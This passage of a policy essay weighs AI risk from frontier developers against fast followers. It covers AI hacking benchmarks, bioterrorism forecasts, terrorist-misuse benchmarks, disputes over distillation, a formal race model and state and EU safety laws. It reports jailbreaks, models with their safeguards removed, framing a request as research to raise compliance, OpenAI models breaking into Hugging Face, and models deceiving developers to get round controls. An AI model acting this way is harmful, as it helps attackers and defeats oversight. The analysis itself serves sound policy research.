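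Suppose an organisation takes 30 days to install an update. If an expert needs 20 days to work out an attack from the published fix, the organisation is vulnerable to that attack for ten days. If a model needs two days, it is vulnerable for 28. An organisation that installs updates within a day avoids both attacks. Easier attacks therefore hurt slow organisations most, including many that attackers previously ignored because they were not worth the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that poorly defended organisations will spend more on security, but probably only after they have suffered substantial damage.

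The defenders' argument is therefore stronger for finding flaws than for protecting everyone who has them. jyn similarly argues that AI can find and fix flaws across the industry in the time left, but that getting the fixes installed is the hard part. An open model makes finding and fixing flaws cheaper for software makers that Glasswing left out, but getting the fixes installed still depends on money and staff. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* objects that governments and companies spend heavily on restricting access and too little on making systems harder to attack. That imbalance would be a mistake even if Z.ai should not have published GLM-5.3, because another open model was likely to follow.

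### Who caused the risk

Anthropic built the capability first, but OpenAI was close behind. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that require turning a known flaw into an attack. Willison reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at 157 of them and GPT-5.5 at 120. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had not built its model, the world would probably have learned less than a month later that AI could do this.

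Z.ai also seems to have reached the capability largely through its own training. It made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further on a larger and more varied set of tasks, some of which rewarded finding security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model became better at exploiting flaws than Z.ai had aimed for. Few people outside Glasswing could use Mythos Preview, so Z.ai had little opportunity to copy it directly. Anthropic's announcement may have encouraged Z.ai by showing what was possible, but how much is unknown.

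Z.ai had more control over who could use the skill. While Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, an outside attacker would have had to steal the model or get access through a partner. Z.ai knew GLM-5.3 was dangerous enough to delay, then released it to everyone with safeguards that were easy to remove. Even before that release, Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the follower's open model was the more urgent problem. That seems right for deliberate attacks by outsiders, and Z.ai bears most of the responsibility for the risk GLM-5.3 added.

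Frontier developers can still cause harm in other ways. The models that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which had reduced their refusals for an internal test, and no follower was involved.

Z.ai can also say that another follower would soon have done the same. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, about ten weeks after GLM-5.3's, and Ament and colleagues thought early results suggested it might be better at hacking than GLM-5.3. A rule that stopped only Z.ai might therefore have given defenders about ten more weeks. To give them much longer, it would have had to cover every developer about to publish a model with the same skill.

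## Biological attack and the Belfer Center's forecast

Defenders had almost five months to prepare before Z.ai published a model with much of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill. The same head start would probably help much less against a biological attack, which could also kill far more people. The argument that fast followers add the greater risk is therefore strongest in biology.

### Why a few months may not be enough

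In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei worried that biology would strongly favour attackers, though he ranked misuse second to authoritarian governments building the most powerful AI. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, whereas a defence would take years even in the best case. His example of the best case is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use.

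Hacking is different mainly because software makers can copy a fix. Once Mozilla has repaired a flaw in Firefox, it can send the repair to every user at almost no cost. A vaccine still needs trials, production and delivery to each person, no matter how quickly AI can design it.

Suppose an open-weight model can help with such an attack six months after the first closed model can, and a defence takes two years. Even if work on the defence starts the day the closed model is ready, people are unprotected for 18 months after the open-weight model arrives. If AI halves the time the defence takes, they are still unprotected for six months. Governments can shorten this period with protection that works against many diseases, such as stocks of masks and better detection of outbreaks, but they would have to pay for it before anyone had attacked.

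The number of people with access also matters, as in the earlier calculation with many groups. Publishing a capability puts it within reach of the rare person who wants to start a pandemic, and because a contagious disease spreads by itself, that person could do enormous harm without a large organisation.

People disagree about how many terrorists would try. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many feared uses of AI remain hypothetical and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also predicts that AI will change terrorism gradually.

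This is a good reason to expect few biological attacks, but a weaker reason to expect terrorists to ignore AI, because chatbots are cheap and easy to use. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, describes interviews with former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years ago. The group has used it in combat and in daily operations, which have little to do with biology.

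### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

Juelich also co-wrote *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October. A pre-mortem assumes that something has gone badly wrong and works backwards to the likely causes. Stephen Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that the researchers hoped to help prevent the first attack or, failing that, to speed up a better-informed discussion afterwards that could prevent a second.

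The Belfer Center's forecast counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on frontier AI use the same thresholds. A costly hacking attack could qualify without killing anyone, so the forecast covers much more than biology.

According to the Belfer Center's *Technical AI Governance Research*, the evidence comes from AI safety research and three years of criminal misuse of frontier models. That record contains no major AI-enabled attack, so any forecast of biological attack has to extrapolate from lesser crimes.

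The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that later events could prove wrong. Casper told Pazzanese that the attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. He also thought the means of attack were fairly predictable, because developers and government institutes already concentrate on biological, chemical and hacking risks.

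Casper's forecast about the model groups developers more by their safeguards than by their rank, placing a leader with poor safeguards alongside a follower that publishes weights. FAR.AI's cheap jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed that a leader could realistically have poor safeguards.

The forecast may be difficult to prove wrong, because any closed model that helped in an attack will look poorly safeguarded afterward. To test the forecast fairly, someone would have to rate the safeguards beforehand, as FAR.AI did when it estimated the cost of defeating them. An attack using a model whose safeguards had been rated highly would then count against the forecast. So would an attack using a closed model well behind the frontier.

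Casper and colleagues also examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack. Casper's earlier work on open-weight models suggests that one such mistake might be including dangerous material in the training data. Casper (2025) reported in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that selecting training data carefully made models about ten times as resistant to tampering. But even the best techniques withstood at most a couple of hundred steps of further training meant to undo them.

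Distributors decide which models to host. Casper found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly trained to lack safeguards, and anyone could find them by searching for words such as "uncensored". Removing them would make them harder to find, although people who had already downloaded them would keep their copies. Governments decide whether to require testing before a model's release, and none required it for GLM-5.2.

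### What models will tell a would-be terrorist

In July 2026, the British nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism reported the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which compared how readily 23 open-weight models and four closed ones helped with 26 kinds of terrorist misuse. The researchers asked each question once, without a jailbreak or a follow-up, so a persistent user could probably get more help. They worded each request in three ways, giving a harmful purpose, a benign one such as research, or no purpose.

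About a third of the nearly 2,500 answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return. The models refused 57% of the time, and another 15% of the time they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it. Changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised the share of requests they complied with from 17% to 42%. GLM-5.2 had shown the same weakness in CAISI's hacking tests.

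Open-weight models with their safeguards in place were not consistently less safe than closed ones. The two safest models were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. But two open-weight models whose safeguards outsiders had removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

The pilot is weak evidence about pandemics. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public sources. That category is broad, and Tech Against Terrorism's example of accurate instructions was about explosives.

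A larger round in October covered more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject. This standard is strict, but it is reasonable for open-weight models because an attacker with a private copy can also ask hundreds of times.

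The leading closed models can fail too. Juelich reports that in November the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The plans included bombings in American cities and strikes on the electricity grid. Claude had been among the safest models in the pilot, so a good result on one test does not show that a model is safe. The four developers can at least correct these failures.

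### Whether a small attack would come first

Scott Alexander sees little point in campaigning against open weights now, though he accepts that they could help terrorists. His argument in the Astral Codex Ten essay starts from the prediction that AI will help slightly with biological attacks before it helps vastly. The median death toll of the attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list is zero, and most of the agents that terrorists have traditionally favoured are poorly suited to mass killing. An early AI-assisted attack would therefore probably be small.

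Alexander argues that the public hates preparing for a disaster but reacts strongly once one begins, citing 9/11 and Covid-19, so he expects a small attack to bring a ban on open weights. He thinks people worried about AI would waste their political influence by demanding a ban earlier, because the coalition in favour of open weights is strong and would probably win. He argues that they should save that influence for preventing takeover by a superintelligence, which would give no warning.

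There is some support for the idea that an attack would lead to a ban. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and influenced President Bush's thinking about terrorism. According to Breaking Defense (2026), a major AI-enabled attack would make heavy-handed rules more likely, including restrictions on distributing models.

Smaller attacks have had less effect so far. By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 plots and attacks in which AI gave practical help, and linked them to more than 70 deaths. Alexander also expects hacking alone to get people's attention. But neither those deaths nor October's run of serious software flaws stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. A biological attack would frighten people more, but Alexander seems too confident in predicting that two deaths would be enough.

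People would also have to recognise the warning. If the typical biological attack kills nobody, one that is twice as effective will usually kill nobody either. Investigators might never learn that AI had helped, since an attacker who runs a private copy of a model leaves no records with the developer.

Even a recognisable attack may not come in time, as Alexander concedes. Some invented numbers give an idea of how much this matters. If the help AI gives doubled every 3.6 months, like METR's time horizons, going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective would take nine doublings, or about 32 months. With attempts at random times, the chance of at least one recognised attempt in that period is

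1 − e^(−recognised attempts per year × years)

| AI-assisted attempts | Share that investigators recognise | Chance of a warning within 32 months |
|---|---|---|
| One every two years | All | 74% |
| One every two years | Half | 49% |
| One every ten years | Half | 13% |
| Two a year | Half | 93% |

The last row reflects Alexander's reply that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If so, a warning becomes much more likely, but each additional attempt is also another chance of catastrophe.

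The calculation assumes that AI's help to attackers grows smoothly. If an attack has five steps that must all succeed, and an attacker has a 10% chance at each, the attack has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding. A model that doubles the chance at every step makes the whole attack 32 times as likely to succeed. Steady progress on each step could therefore take AI from giving slight help to giving much more in a single release, leaving little time for a small attack to come first.

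### What a ban would leave in circulation

Even if the warning came, a ban would not recall the weights developers had already published. If a small attack came a year after open models had doubled attackers' effectiveness, and governments needed six months to agree on a ban, that effectiveness would have doubled five more times at the same pace. Attackers would keep models that made them 64 times as effective. The ban would still be worthwhile because it would prevent the release of more dangerous models, but it would come too late for Alexander's purpose.

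A ban in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to publish open-weight models, and most of the capable ones are Chinese. In Anthropic's statement, Amodei rejects banning American businesses from using Chinese models, because terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Alexander's strategy makes more sense for hacking, where small attacks are common and usually do limited damage. He may also be right that takeover by a superintelligence deserves more political effort than bioterrorism, since it would come without warning. But bioterrorism may not come with enough warning either, so waiting for the first biological attack is a poor plan.

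### A limit for every developer

A rule would therefore have to be in force before the first dangerous release. It should apply to any model with a specified capability, such as being able to give an untrained person substantial help in causing a pandemic. Such a model is just as dangerous when it comes from a follower or when ten better models exist.

Amodei's proposal comes close to this. He wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed and from any country, with weaker ones exempt. A closed model that crossed the limit would then need safeguards that had survived serious attempts to defeat them. An open-weight model would also need safeguards that survive people modifying it. No developer has publicly shown that it can meet that standard, so for now developers would have to keep the weights of such models private.

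The tests would have to measure what a model can do separately from what it agrees to do. Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark mostly measures willingness, which is useful for assessing a closed model but much less so for an open one, because anyone can remove its refusals. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss is a better example of how to test open-weight models, because the researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible before evaluating it.

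A limit of this kind might also use up less political influence than the ban Alexander thinks is hopeless. He does not object to policies that are good for other reasons and happen to restrict open weights. Amodei thought in July that there was close to a consensus in favour of testing, since the Trump administration had moved towards it and recent industry proposals would cover both open and closed models.

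Amodei adds that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. Without that cooperation, the limit would bind American developers but leave Z.ai and Moonshot free to publish whatever they could build.

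## Kimi K3: what followers take from leaders and how they press them

The risks from leaders and followers are harder to compare because each affects the other. Followers learn from leaders' models, and a follower close behind gives leaders a reason to hurry. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, is a good example of both.

### How near the frontier it came

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. It was by far the largest open-weight model at the time, almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. Few people could run the model at home, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips.

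Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), concedes that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Fable 5 had come out only 37 days before K3. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 30. But Moonshot chose the benchmarks. Most tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested hacking or biology.

Broader measures put K3 further behind. Using early results, scaling01 calculated that K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's general index. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed that the gap was six months and thought it was larger in pre-training, when a model learns from a large body of text, than in the later training that shapes how the model works and answers.

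K3 was strongest at some of the work of building AI. scaling01 ranked it alongside Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations efficiently on a chip. Moonshot reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in the project. A follower was therefore already using AI to speed up its AI research, although kernels are a narrow part of it.

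In hacking, K3 was much further from the frontier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that the British and American government institutes ran together before Moonshot published the weights. They used ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome flaws on which CAISI had already tested GLM-5.2. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models averaged 20. With so few tasks, K3's true success rate could be as high as about 7%. With partial credit, K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

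The institutes also tested K3 on the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had used before. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

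As in CAISI's earlier tests, the institutes switched off the closed models' external safeguards. They did not need to do this for K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Like GLM-5.2, K3 was therefore worse at hacking than the closed models but less likely to refuse to do it.

### How a follower learns from a leader's model

To distil a closed model, a follower sends it a large number of prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. If x is a prompt and y is the stronger model's answer, the training reduces the average of

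−log q(y | x)

where q(y | x) is the probability that the follower's model would give the same answer. The follower never sees the leader's weights. It can also ask the stronger model to grade its own model's answers, which scaling01 counts as a form of distillation.

Distillation takes little compute because the follower learns from a stronger model's good answers instead of having to find solutions itself. A model that learns by trial and error may fail at a difficult problem hundreds of times before it succeeds once. But distillation teaches the follower much less about subjects that its prompts did not cover or that the stronger model refused to discuss.

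The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results at building exploits. One plausible mechanism is that a leader's safeguards also make its dangerous skills harder to copy. When Fable 5 refused a request in one of Moonshot's own tests, the software passed it to the older Opus 4.8. A follower that asked Fable 5 for exploits might therefore collect refusals or a weaker model's attempts.

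If that is right, refusals prevent direct misuse and also slow the spread of a dangerous skill. But they did not slow it for long. A month after K3, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which could build complete exploits, apparently because of Z.ai's own training.

### The dispute over Fable 5

In July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the US government had information that Moonshot had developed K3 by distilling Fable 5. According to the German broadcaster DW, Kratsios also accused the company of building a sophisticated system for distilling American models and switching between access methods to avoid detection. The administration objected to the copying, but it was defending open-weight models at the same time, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

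China's Ministry of Commerce answered on 27 July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), that the accusation had no evidence or legal basis and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models themselves. In its launch post, Moonshot does not mention distillation. It says new designs and better training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computing power into ability.

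The ministry has a point about American companies. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. But Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to use, whereas Anthropic says people used hundreds of fake accounts to access Claude. In February, Anthropic linked more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that by September, Anthropic had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges in suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

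There is good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. It adds that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere.

The evidence that K3 copied Fable 5 in particular is weaker. The exchanges Anthropic reported in February predate Fable 5, so they could only have involved earlier models. Moonshot also announced K3 just 37 days after Fable 5's release. Training a model as large as K3 probably takes months, so Fable 5's answers could have influenced only the last stages. Mowshowitz's judgement that K3 was "somewhat distilled", and closer to the frontier in its later training, fits a modest, late contribution.

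### How much distillation shortens the lag

The most direct estimate of how much distillation helps a follower comes from DeepSeek. The News International reports that DeepSeek researchers estimated internally in October that they were three to six months behind the best American models and would be nine months behind if they completely lost access to distillation. By that estimate, distillation shortens their lag by three to six months. If the lag grew from 4.5 months, the midpoint of their estimate, to nine, then at the doubling time METR measured, the leader could handle tasks 5.7 times as long as its follower can, up from 2.4 times.

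A delay at Z.ai also suggests that distillation matters. The company planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). An unnamed source attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime.

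scaling01 looked for an indirect sign and found that Chinese companies' scores had risen faster than American companies' since about autumn 2025, even though they had less computing power. Distillation could explain this, but so could tuning models to popular benchmarks. It is also easier to make progress when somebody else has shown what works. scaling01 looked only at the two fastest-growing Chinese companies, which may simply have been lucky, and does not consider this a good way to measure distillation.

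### What restraint at the frontier would do to followers

If followers depend on leaders, restraint at the frontier slows both. danielms wants frontier development to stop. The usual objection is that followers would carry on, and they would, but perhaps more slowly.

Suppose the leaders stop training new models but keep selling their existing ones, and the best follower is 4.5 months behind. The follower can keep copying until it catches up, but then it has nothing better to learn from. If half of its earlier pace came from copying, it now advances half as fast. After a year, it has spent 4.5 months catching up and 7.5 months at half speed, so it is less than four months past where the leaders stopped. Without the halt, the frontier would have advanced 12 months.

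If a leader instead keeps training but stops selling access, followers have less to copy, but the leader still builds the systems that danielms fears. Restricting access may also do little to slow followers. Anthropic let few people use Claude Mythos Preview, and Z.ai still came close to matching its hacking skill in less than five months. Followers do their own research, so copying may account for much less than half of their pace.

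Followers also need chips, however much they copy. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI doubts that learning from leaders can make up for having a tenth of their computing power. Even a company that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leaders would move further ahead in that time. According to Epoch, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently still have a lot to work out for themselves.

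The United States has tried to limit both chips and distillation. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence before Chinese companies can use large clusters of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Distillation weakens such rules because it lets a company do more with the chips it has, so a government that wanted to hold followers back would have to restrict both distillation and chips.

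### How a close follower makes a leader less careful

Followers can increase the risk at the frontier by putting pressure on leaders to be less cautious. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), while Fable 5 cost $50, so customers had a strong reason to switch unless Fable 5 was clearly better. Safety testing also takes time, and scaling01 guesses that American companies' more thorough testing could add a month to the true gap. A leader two months ahead loses half its lead if it tests for a month.

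*Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

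A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the follower lets the leader win at safety level s, it can expect a value of s(1 − e). If it wants to overtake, it has to make up for being Δ behind by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, and that is also the value it can expect from winning. It therefore overtakes only if

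s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing the race, so it chooses

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1

This matches the paper's result. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower's expected payoff would be 0.3 from letting the leader win and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so the follower would overtake.

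| Leader's lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Halving the lead raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%. The follower causes this increase just by being closer, but any disaster would come from the leader's system, so a count of disasters by developer would attribute them all to the leader.

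Distillation can cause this kind of change. DeepSeek's estimate implies that it cuts the leaders' advantage from nine months to between three and six. A leader whose rivals distill its model therefore has less time to be careful.

The model also implies that a rule binding only the leader can make it less careful, because slowing the leader without stopping it shortens its lead. Slowing the follower has the opposite effect.

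### More teams and more information

When teams know each other's capabilities, adding more teams always increases the danger, because the best two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and μ, the best of n teams leads the second best by μ/(n + 1) on average, so the average lead is half as large with five teams as with two.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know only their own capability, or nobody's. With μ = 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

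| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 70% | 88% |
| Only its own | 87% | 92% |
| Everyone's | 80% | 90% |

The paper finds that complete ignorance is always safest, because a team that does not know whether it is ahead or behind cannot respond to a close rival. In this example, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, but the paper finds the reverse when there is greater enmity and a wider spread of capabilities. A wider spread also makes everyone safer, because cutting precautions is less likely to decide the race. If teams know only their own capability and the spread is wide enough, adding teams lowers the risk, since a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win.

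Real developers are somewhere in between, since they can test each other's public models within days but know much less about unreleased ones. Keeping capabilities secret would not clearly make developers safer, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

### Where the race model could be wrong

The direction of the effects is more useful than the percentages, though it depends on several assumptions. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity or put safety and capability on the same scale.

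One assumption is that the first team to finish takes everything. This may be roughly true of a superintelligence, but it is not true of models like K3, which compete with many others and soon have successors. If coming second still brings large rewards, a leader has less reason to cut corners.

The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, replied that an AI needs some kinds of safety to work in the real world at all. For example, customers do not want an agent that ignores instructions. Moonshot warns in its launch post that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear, and fixing that would improve the product. The objection is weaker for precautions that customers do not notice, such as checking whether a model could help make a pathogen.

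Another assumption is that teams agree about how dangerous their choices are. A follower that underestimates the risk would overtake sooner than the formula predicts. The same commenter suggested adding a government regulator, which could punish a team for skimping on safety and so change what that team gains by winning.

Finally, the model leaves out misuse. In it, the race ends once the winner has built its AI, and nobody publishes a copy months later. The model supports the view that disaster would happen at the frontier and that followers would be partly to blame, but it cannot show whether a follower's release would do more harm than the leader's system.

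K3 is only weak evidence that such a race is happening. It put commercial pressure on the leaders, but that does not mean any of them cut safety work. scaling01 even suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models because they were unsure how the law would treat them.

### Amodei's third view

Eleven days after Moonshot announced K3, Anthropic published a statement by Dario Amodei that fits neither the frontier view nor the follower view. His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, which could give it permanent military superiority or let it repress its own people far more deeply than before. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most capable threat but not the only one. His second worry is misuse, together with the chance that powerful models have serious alignment problems.

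On this view, the worst outcome is that a follower becomes the leader, whether or not it publishes its weights. Amodei writes that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

Amodei proposes that the United States stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, crack down on smuggling, and act against industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring China within a few months of the frontier but not level with it. These measures are mainly meant to keep China behind. He also proposes mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models to address misuse and misalignment.

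The race model gives some support to keeping China behind, because a leader with a longer lead can be more careful. But the policy could fail if it also increases enmity. Suppose restrictions on chips and distillation increase the lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but resentment increases enmity from 0.5 to 0.75. The leader's safety level would still be 0.4, so the restrictions would have achieved nothing. China already seems resentful. Its Ministry of Commerce called the American threats of sanctions hegemonic and promised to take all necessary measures in response. Amodei's testing proposal depends on China's cooperation, which may be harder to get while the United States is trying to hold China back.

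Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Anthropic's absence from the industry letter fuelled accusations that it was using safety concerns to protect its business. The accusers included the investor David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI. Amodei replied that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would shield American companies from competition, and that he had never asked for one.

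That reply answers the charge about a ban, but not the suspicion about the measures he does support. Limits on chips and distillation would hold back companies that sell similar models for less than a third of Anthropic's price. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic too, but a large company can afford it more easily than a small one. Still, a policy that benefits Anthropic can also work. DeepSeek's researchers, who have no interest in helping Anthropic, estimated that losing distillation would put them up to six months further behind.

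## Whom current laws and proposed bans would bind

Governments have so far written AI safety laws mainly for the developers of the most capable models. No American law would have stopped Z.ai from publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, and most proposals for stricter rules also start with the leading developers. Whether that is a mistake depends on each rule's threshold and what companies that cross it must do.

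### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and became the model for the other states. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as large, and has more duties, if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

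Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. About every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers, large or small, must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. None of these rules forbids a company to build or release a model.

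California's legislature said it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It added that models from behind the frontier might pose a catastrophic risk in future, and that the state might then need another law. California therefore adopted the frontier view, but only for now. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than eleven months after the governor signed the act.

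The act's attention to internal use fits the frontier view well, because a company could lose control of a model it never releases. But the act defines an incident narrowly. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, nobody was hurt, and the damage was presumably far below the act's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage. OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach only if the models had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

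SB 53 applies the same rules to open-weight and closed models, but in practice the duties are lighter for open ones. Its definition of deployment includes letting others modify or copy a model, so publishing weights triggers the same report as opening a paid service. That report may come out at the same time as the weights, when it is too late to change the decision to release them. A developer must also report the incidents it discovers, but one that has published its weights sees little of what people do with them.

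The act handles marginal risk better than most company policies do. It exempts information a model gives out only if people can already find it somewhere other than in another AI model. A developer therefore can't justify a release by pointing to a competitor's open model, so successive releases can't gradually raise the baseline for measuring that risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same two thresholds. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), large developers must also register with the state, and every frontier developer must report a critical incident within 72 hours. As in California, the public has no right to see the reports. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For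 a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as modelled on the other two laws. It also starts in 2027, but it adds annual audits of safety practices by independent outsiders (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Audits are an improvement for anyone worried about the leading companies, since a safety framework does little if nobody checks that the company follows it.

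AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, defends starting with transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a fair argument for the laws' duties but not for their thresholds, which are as detailed as any rule and can go out of date just as quickly.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can add models below that threshold on other grounds, such as their capabilities or number of users. Since August 2025, developers that put new models of this kind on the European market have had to test them, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The rules apply equally to Chinese, American and European companies.

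Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk. The Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but that would not recall copies people had already downloaded.

The Act covers followers better than the state laws do, but it defines systemic risk by whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A follower's model could therefore stop meeting the definition when the leading models improve, even though it would be no less dangerous. The Act also applies mainly to models on the market, so it might not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. For loss of control, that gap is larger than any in SB 53.

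### The White House's voluntary review

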